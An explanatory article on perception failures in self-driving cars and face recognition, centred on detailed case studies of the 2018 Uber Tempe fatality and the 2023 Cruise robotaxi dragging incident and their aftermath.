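# When machines misread people: perception errors in self-driving cars, robots, drones, face login and augmented reality

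## What does a perception system do, and how can it be wrong?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of what is around it. Self-driving cars use one to find other road users, drones to keep clear of people and obstacles, and service robots to move through rooms where people walk about. Face login on a phone is a perception system with a narrower job, and augmented reality headsets use one to place virtual objects on real tables. All these machines act on the description, usually before any person has looked at it. If it is wrong about someone, that person may be injured, robbed or locked out, although many such errors have no effect.

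Engineers call the steps that produce this description a perception pipeline. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's pipeline into four stages. Sensors record the surroundings. A processing step cleans the readings and aligns them, so that a point from one sensor and a pixel from another refer to the same spot at the same moment. Algorithms then detect, classify and track objects. The output is a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. The planning software works from that list, so it plans as if a person missing from the list were not on the road.

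### From one frame to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at night, 100 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 45 miles an hour. The car's sensors produce data in short slices called frames. Each frame contains a camera image, some radar echoes, and a cloud of points from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The software first performs detection, which means marking where something is present, typically by drawing a box around a group of pixels or points and giving the box a score. It then performs classification, which means identifying what kind of thing is in the box.

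The list of labels a perception system chooses from can be very short. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives an unusually detailed public account of such software in its *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and put anything it could not identify under "other".

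Tracking links the new box to boxes from earlier frames, treating them as one object with a heading and a speed. A single lidar frame gives only an object's position, so the speed of a newly detected object is unknown. Path prediction then estimates where the object will go. Uber's software gave most labelled objects a goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths, which it updated with each new position.

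A car needs this stage because people move as it approaches. At 45 miles an hour, the car covers the 100 metres in about five seconds. In that time, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about seven metres, roughly two lanes. Software that considered only the woman's present position would treat the car's lane as clear until she was in it.

Planning compares her likely paths with the car's and changes the car's speed or course if they cross. Control turns the new plan into commands for the throttle, steering and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

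Real systems are not divided this neatly. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, used to have separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. It has since merged them into a few large models, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

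Modular and end-to-end driving systems differ less than their names suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that goes straight from camera data to planned paths but also outputs the objects it has found. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design. Engineers train the model as a whole, but it still outputs explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network is too hard to inspect. That worry is reasonable, but Waymo also has an interest in raising it, since its rivals build such networks. Detection, tracking and the rest are best understood as jobs that any driving system has to do, whether it uses one network or several.

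### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

Cameras record colour and fine detail, and of the three main sensors only they can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. They depend on outside light, so darkness and glare degrade their images, as does a dirty lens. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night. It gives a distance for each point it records, which makes it good at capturing shape and position, but the points are sparser far from the car. Lidar is also poor at picking up dark or mirror-like surfaces, according to *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, so it may have trouble detecting a black coat.

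Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures distance and speed and keeps working in weather where the other two fail, but its image lacks detail. Wood returns almost no echo and metal a strong one, so a car stands out far more clearly than a person. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the three as follows.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
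| Colour | High | None | None |
| Performance in rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Performance in fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Performance at night | Medium | High | High |
| Cost | Low | High | Medium |

As the fog row shows, the only sensor that still works well in fog is also the least able to identify what it detects, so a car may register that something is moving ahead without any good evidence that it is a person. Ratings like these go out of date quickly, though. Waymo (2026), describing its own product, claims that its newest cameras capture detail in deep shadow even with headlights shining straight into them, and that its lidar now works better in bad weather and road spray.

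Carmakers disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's current system. Waymo told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds working together. Axios concluded that Waymo's experience supports using all three but doesn't settle the question.

A system with several sensors must also choose when to combine their data. It can merge the raw data, merge features extracted from each sensor's data, or draw a separate conclusion from each sensor and compare the conclusions at the end. Wei and colleagues report that merging features is now the most common choice. This lets weak evidence from two sensors add up, but Gupta and Passerone point out that a disturbance in one sensor can also spread into the shared result before anything has checked it. Separate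 conclusions are easier to check against each other, but comparing only the conclusions loses some of the joint evidence.

### Misses, false alarms, lost tracks and wrong labels

A detector can fail to report something that is there, which is a miss, or report something that is not there, which is a false alarm. Detectors usually attach a score to each candidate, and the software keeps the candidates whose score reaches a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

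Suppose the detector scores the woman in her black coat at 0.4 and a cloud of steam over a drain at 0.5. With the threshold at 0.3, the car brakes for both. At 0.45 it brakes only for the steam, and at 0.6 it brakes for neither. No threshold makes it brake for the woman but not the steam; that would take a better detector or a second sensor. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little without the miss rate at the same threshold.

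False alarms on the road are also dangerous, because the driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard for no reason. Uber's engineers were worried enough about this that they made their software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It did not record how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

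The software can also detect someone but get the description wrong. In a lost track, it finds the woman again but fails to connect the new box with the old ones, perhaps because a parked van hid her for a moment. It lists her as a new object with no history, so the tracker has to estimate her speed and direction again.

A perception system can detect a pedestrian but give her the wrong label. This matters because the system uses the label to predict her path. Uber's software predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, so if it labelled a person walking across the road as a bicycle, the predicted path could be at right angles to her real one. A labelling error can also lead to other errors. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, which had much the same effect as losing track of it.

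### Errors that arise by themselves and errors that somebody causes

Many errors happen without anyone trying to cause them, partly because of the data the models learn from. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) note in *All You Need for Object Detection* that driving datasets seldom capture near-collisions or pedestrians crossing in low light. Most of the data shows ordinary scenes, so a model gets the least practice on the scenes where an error would do the most harm. Models also get little practice on people in unusual positions, such as someone crouching to pick up a dropped bag, and on objects that rarely appear on roads. Face systems also make errors that nobody intends. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), failures to match two photos of the same person depend strongly on image quality.

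Other errors are caused deliberately. An adversarial pattern, printed on a patch or a shirt for example, is computed to make a classifier or detector give a wrong answer. Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that imitate an object in front of a lidar.

Natural errors and deliberate attacks can have the same physical cause. In an experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. Low sun between two buildings might light a sign just as strangely, but in the experiment someone chose where the light fell. Engineers can estimate how often natural errors occur by driving enough miles. An attacker looks for a case that fails, however rare, so a good average is much less reassuring about attacks. Natural conditions can also affect attacks, since darkness and rain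 can strengthen or hide them.

### Whose face, and is it live?

A face login system has to decide whether the new image matches the stored one, and whether it comes from a live person or a fake. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) presents these two questions together. For the first, the system compares the images and produces a score, and NIST (2019) counts a match when the score reaches a threshold. Raising that threshold pushes false matches towards zero and wrongful refusals towards 100%, the same trade-off as in the car.

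The second question is needed because a fake can correctly pass the first, since a printed photo of the account holder does show the account holder. Faces are easy to photograph, so the system cannot rely on keeping them secret. Schuckers quotes a 2001 line from the security researcher Denning: "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts." A thief can hold a photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera, which specialists call a presentation attack, or feed false video into the system behind the camera, which is an injection attack.

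Matching itself comes in two forms. In a one-to-one check, a person claims an identity and the software compares the face with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks. In a one-to-many search, the software compares the face with everyone in a database. Searching is harder, because each extra entry is another chance of a false match. As long as the chances stay small they simply add up, and NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a formula that, in its simplest form, reads:

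chance of a false match in a search ≈ false match rate per comparison × number of people in the database

In one set of its 2019 tests, NIST used a threshold at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons between mugshots of different people produced a match. At that threshold, an impostor who tries one phone has a 0.003% chance of being accepted. If the same face is compared with 1,000 strangers, the chance of at least one false match is about 3%. The 3% estimate relies on an approximation, and NIST mentions an algorithm that does not follow it. The full formula also adds up the demographic groups separately, since false match rates differ between them.

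How much an error matters depends on the use. NIST contrasts searches where a match is expected, such as a boarding gate checking travellers against a gallery of those due to fly, with searches where one is not, such as a casino checking for compulsive gamblers. A missed match at the gate delays a legitimate passenger, while one at the casino lets in someone the search was meant to stop.

### When the machine acts on the error

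A photo-sorting program that labels a woman as a bicycle puts the picture in the wrong album, and somebody can move it later. The car on the dark road has five seconds, and correcting the label afterward can't undo a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that in physical AI there is "no click reboot or reload or refresh".

Face login has a similar problem, but the more serious error there is usually a false match, whereas on the road it is a miss. Patrick Grother of NIST points out that a refused login may be only an inconvenience, because a second attempt usually works. A false match can let in an impostor, who may take money before anyone notices. A carmaker therefore has reason to set the threshold low and accept some needless braking, while a bank has reason to set it high and turn away some genuine customers.

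## Why did Uber's test car not brake for the woman it had detected in 2018?

Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which left enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and at that point its rules kept it from braking.

The crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, a street-lit road with a 45 mph limit, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. It was on its second lap of a test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez,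 an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

### The last six seconds

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's report on the car's software and the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber supplied the recordings. Investigators could check the speeds against Volvo's recorders, but they had only Uber's data for the labels.

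| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her, as a new object |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static | |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and left lane | |
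| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises the hazard and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
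| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |

"Static" means the software expected the object to stay where it was. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next junction, not in reaction to Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How changing labels hid a steady walk

Going by the road widths in the final report, Herzberg covered roughly 30 feet at an ordinary walking pace between the first detection and the impact. Her positions formed a line leading into the car's lane. Uber's software never used them all together, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label, and no label lasted much longer than a second.

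The labels also led to wrong predictions because the software used them to assign each object a goal. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Herzberg had that label from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact and walked about five feet in that time. Whenever the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than a moment, the software assumed the usual goal of following the lane. It therefore expected her to move up the left lane beside the Volvo, where she would have been in no danger.

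That goal seems to have outweighed the sensor data. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to a second of position data. Herzberg moved about six feet sideways in that time, yet the predicted path stayed in the left lane. Keeping the whole history might therefore not have been enough, because the software also had to allow for somebody crossing.

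Even the right label would have been of limited help. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from the person's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian from one reading to the next. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the narrower NTSB analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they might cross in the middle of a block. The agency's wording on this is not entirely consistent, and the agency never fully explains why the software did not settle on "pedestrian". The bicycle at the woman's side may have contributed.

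Uber had reason to expect people crossing there, but its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives.

### Why the brakes stayed off at the end

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software had again labeled her "other". It assumed she was standing still and planned to pass to her right, but she was walking to the right, into the car's planned path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

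In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber called action suppression and had added because it feared false alarms. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt increase in braking. During the one-second delay, the software looked for another path, and the operator could take over. IEEE Spectrum reports that the car alerted the operator when suppression began, but the final report states that it gave no alert at that point.

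When the second was up, the software braked hard only if doing so within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began slowing gradually, rather than braking fully to make the crash less severe. At 43 mph, the car could not have stopped in the 1.2 seconds before impact, but it could have hit Herzberg at a lower speed, and pedestrians are more likely to survive slower impacts.

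Removing either rule alone would have changed little. Without suppression, the software would still not have braked hard for a crash it calculated it could not prevent. If it had been allowed to brake hard for unavoidable crashes but suppression had remained, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to matter. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, which was more time than it had.

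The Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system, City Safety, might have done better than Uber's. It can detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety.

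Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and angle. The automatic braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided her in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping in time because slowing down gave her longer to walk clear. In the real crash, she was already slightly past the middle of the car's front.

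These are Volvo's own results, and the company assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could avoid or soften a crash with a pedestrian. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom found some independent support when it recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

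### The operator's share and Uber's

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. According to streaming records, a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip.

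Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In each of these accounts, she wasn't watching the road.

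An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car at 5 mph towards a colleague in dark clothing holding a bicycle, and saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen Herzberg. Still, nothing blocked the view, and streetlights lit the place where she crossed.

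The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little action against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving group also had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

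The agency found that two factors outside the company also contributed. Herzberg chose to cross away from a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing well enough. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

There is a good argument for putting the operator first in this list. A test system is bound to fail sometimes, Uber employed her to catch the failures, and she knew the rule against phones. Complacency only partly excuses her, because the programme began streaming at 9:16, before the car reached a public road, rather than after a long, dull drive. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, nevertheless blamed complacency in a statement attached to the report, because she had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble.

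The design still deserves more of the blame than the phrase "probable cause" suggests. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and it already knew from the phone cases that some of its operators would look away. Each time one did, someone crossing the road was protected only by software that made no allowance for their crossing and would not brake hard once it judged a crash unavoidable. Sounding the alert earlier, at 1.2 seconds before impact, would hardly have helped, since Vasquez looked up at about that time anyway. It would have been more useful for the car to slow down, or at least warn her, when the label for something ahead kept changing. The NTSB describes no such response in Uber's software during the more than four seconds when the car was uncertain what was ahead.

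By regulation, the agency does not assign fault or legal liability, so its ranking is not a judgment about who should pay or go to prison.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in most of the places where it had failed Herzberg:

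- The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if that will only soften the crash.
- Braking can build up four times as fast as before.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command takes priority.

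Uber also put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, this version would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path across the road, and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

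The result is encouraging, but it's weak evidence. Uber ran the simulation itself, on one crash whose outcome it already knew. The new version also contained other changes, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Most importantly, the software got the label right in the simulation, so we don't know what it would do if it kept mislabelling someone, which is when keeping the old positions should help. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it had tested this only at up to 25 mph, and the Tempe car was travelling at well over 40.

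### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported, and faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office did not explain further, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

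Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The judge ruled that the offence would count as a misdemeanour only if she completed the sentence, according to MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023).

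## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drive on with a woman beneath it in 2023?

The robotaxi drove on because its software had misread the collision. The car's front wheel had run over a woman, but the software recorded a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. By then it had also lost track of her, so its list of objects contained no person under the car.

The crash happened at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, had run a driverless taxi service in the city since 2021. The car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, was empty. Remote assistants in Arizona could help when a car sent a request, but they did not continuously supervise its driving.

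Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise, which released two reports it had commissioned after the crash (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what the car did. Exponent worked from Cruise's data, and the published copy of its report omits passages Cruise treats as confidential. Philip Koopman (2024), a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions than either firm. He had no data of his own and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

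### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan Sentra to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into that crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled.

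The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | | Lidar detects the woman, and the software starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
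| −2.0 | 17.6 | The robotaxi's software drops her track |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | The software registers a fault because of wheel slip |
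| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### Tracking her without foreseeing the crash

The robotaxi's perception worked until the Nissan hit the woman. The software labelled her correctly from the start and followed her over one crosswalk, along the kerb and into the next. It also tracked the Nissan's position and speed. From about 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them.

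The software did nothing with that information. Exponent found that it checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, and predicted that neither would. It did not account for the Nissan hitting her. Koopman (2024) infers in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the software could not represent such a collision or predict where the people and cars in it would end up.

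Cars do throw pedestrians into other lanes, as Koopman replies to the Cruise employees who called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Nobody could have calculated where the woman would land, but a car can slow down for a crash in the next lane without knowing that.

### Losing her, then putting her in the wrong place

The software stopped tracking the woman about a second after the Nissan struck her, while she was tumbling over its bonnet and roof. It detected her again intermittently, and last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It did not retain the fact that a car had just struck a person a few feet away.

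When the robotaxi finally braked, it was responding to "occupied space", an unidentified object in its way. Cruise's design was better in this respect than the one in Tempe, where changing labels had erased Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the changing label had no effect on what the car did after the impact, but the wrong position did.

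After a collision, a separate part of the software chose the car's response based on the type of object hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear or side. It determined the point of contact from the object's tracked position just before impact. By then the woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, which detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side collision. Because the software rated this as less severe than a frontal collision, the car prepared to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

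The evidence conflicts on where the woman was just before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent puts her face down on the road 0.78 seconds before the impact. But according to a Cruise employee's notes, a remote assistant saw her "flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her. The assistant may have been describing the Nissan, which did carry her on its bonnet. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the assistants mentioned in the notes to check this.

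### A wrong edge on the map

Even after the software misclassified the crash as a side collision, the car could have stayed where it was. The software's chosen response, an "outermost lane stop", required the car to be in the lane nearest the edge of the road. It was already there, with only a bicycle lane to its right. But its stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software treated the spot as unacceptable and the car drove on to find another. On Exponent's account, the car would probably have stayed put if either the collision type or the map had been right. Koopman adds that map errors are inevitable and that a car should be able to cope with one without endangering anybody.

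The car had other evidence of the woman once it was moving. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suspects this was because its training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. The woman's body also resisted the car's motion enough to make a wheel slip.

The car stopped dragging the woman because its left rear wheel was slipping, although the software did not connect the slipping with a person. Once the wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the others, the software treated the difference as a fault in the car and stopped it. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but it took three seconds. Had it not registered a fault, the car could have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly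 told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Cruise said that the Nissan caused the crash and that its own car did what it could. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company wrote that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact" with the woman. This is misleading about the impact, because braking had slowed the car by only half a mile an hour when it hit her, and the hard braking came afterwards.

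Exponent calculated that the last moment at which braking could have prevented the impact was 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the woman landed in the lane. The software sent its braking command about half a second later. No real system reacts instantly, and Koopman accepts that readers may want to allow for some delay. He also acknowledges that a faster trigger would cause more false alarms. Still, an earlier command would probably have made the impact less severe. Exponent agrees that it might have, but did not calculate by how much.

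Exponent assessed what the robotaxi could have done before the woman landed mainly by comparing it with a human driver. Drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes just over a second more. The Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so an ordinary careful driver would probably have hit her too.

That is convincing about people, but software doesn't need two seconds to react. Exponent still wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had responded to the Nissan hitting her. Its own figures make this hard to accept. At 17.6 mph, a car covers about 75 feet in 2.9 seconds, and Exponent had found that 21.5 feet was enough to stop from a slightly higher speed. If the robotaxi had braked hard one second after the Nissan hit her, it would still have had more than twice the distance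 it needed.

More broadly, Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It treats the car as a very capable machine when the car speeds up towards someone in a crosswalk because it predicts that she will be gone in time, but compares it with a person when it reacts late. Koopman thinks the car should have slowed down much earlier. Instead, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, which in his view potentially broke California's rules of the road.

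It is less clear whether the robotaxi was legally required to slow down than whether slowing down would have been safer. The rule that Koopman quotes requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" necessary to protect her, and Cruise could argue that it correctly predicted the woman would clear the lane. The police put most of the blame on the Nissan's driver and also cited the woman for crossing against the signal. But a lower speed would have helped whatever happened next. Koopman points out that she might have noticed the Nissan and run back into the robotaxi's path.

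The dragging was avoidable. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How pulling over became the danger

The car drove on to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated driving system moves to after a fault or crash. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach one. Koopman notes that the standard vocabulary for driving automation, published by the engineering body SAE, defines the term as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible.

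Pulling over usually makes sense, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had particular reason to worry about this, because San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the state had also limited how many robotaxis the company could operate. Koopman suspects that this pressure shaped the decision to let cars move by themselves after a crash, but the published reports do not give this as a reason.

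The rule relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where, which it is least likely to do just after hitting a pedestrian. The person may be too close for the sensors to detect, lying in an unusual position, and no longer matched to the software's earlier track of them because of the impact. Cruise's software used that track to choose between staying still and moving. Moving by mistake could drag someone, while staying still by mistake would block a lane for a few minutes.

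The car called for help, and remote assistants had its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a crash that may have involved a person, the car should wait until a remote assistant confirms that it can move. This would block lanes more often and would work only if the assistant could see enough, but in this case the side camera showed the woman's legs.

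### The recall and the end of the service

Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". A month later the company recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise claimed that the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

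The update changed only the software that classified collisions, and Cruise reported no change to the prediction and tracking that had failed before the impact. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the first one happened. That is too few miles to disprove the estimate, but the record gives no reason to trust it.

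In Koopman's view, the way Cruise reported the crash damaged the company more than the crash itself. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and notes from a meeting that day show a Cruise lawyer calling it the "biggest issue". Cruise staff then met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out, and journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet.

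Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. That finding is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA separately imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

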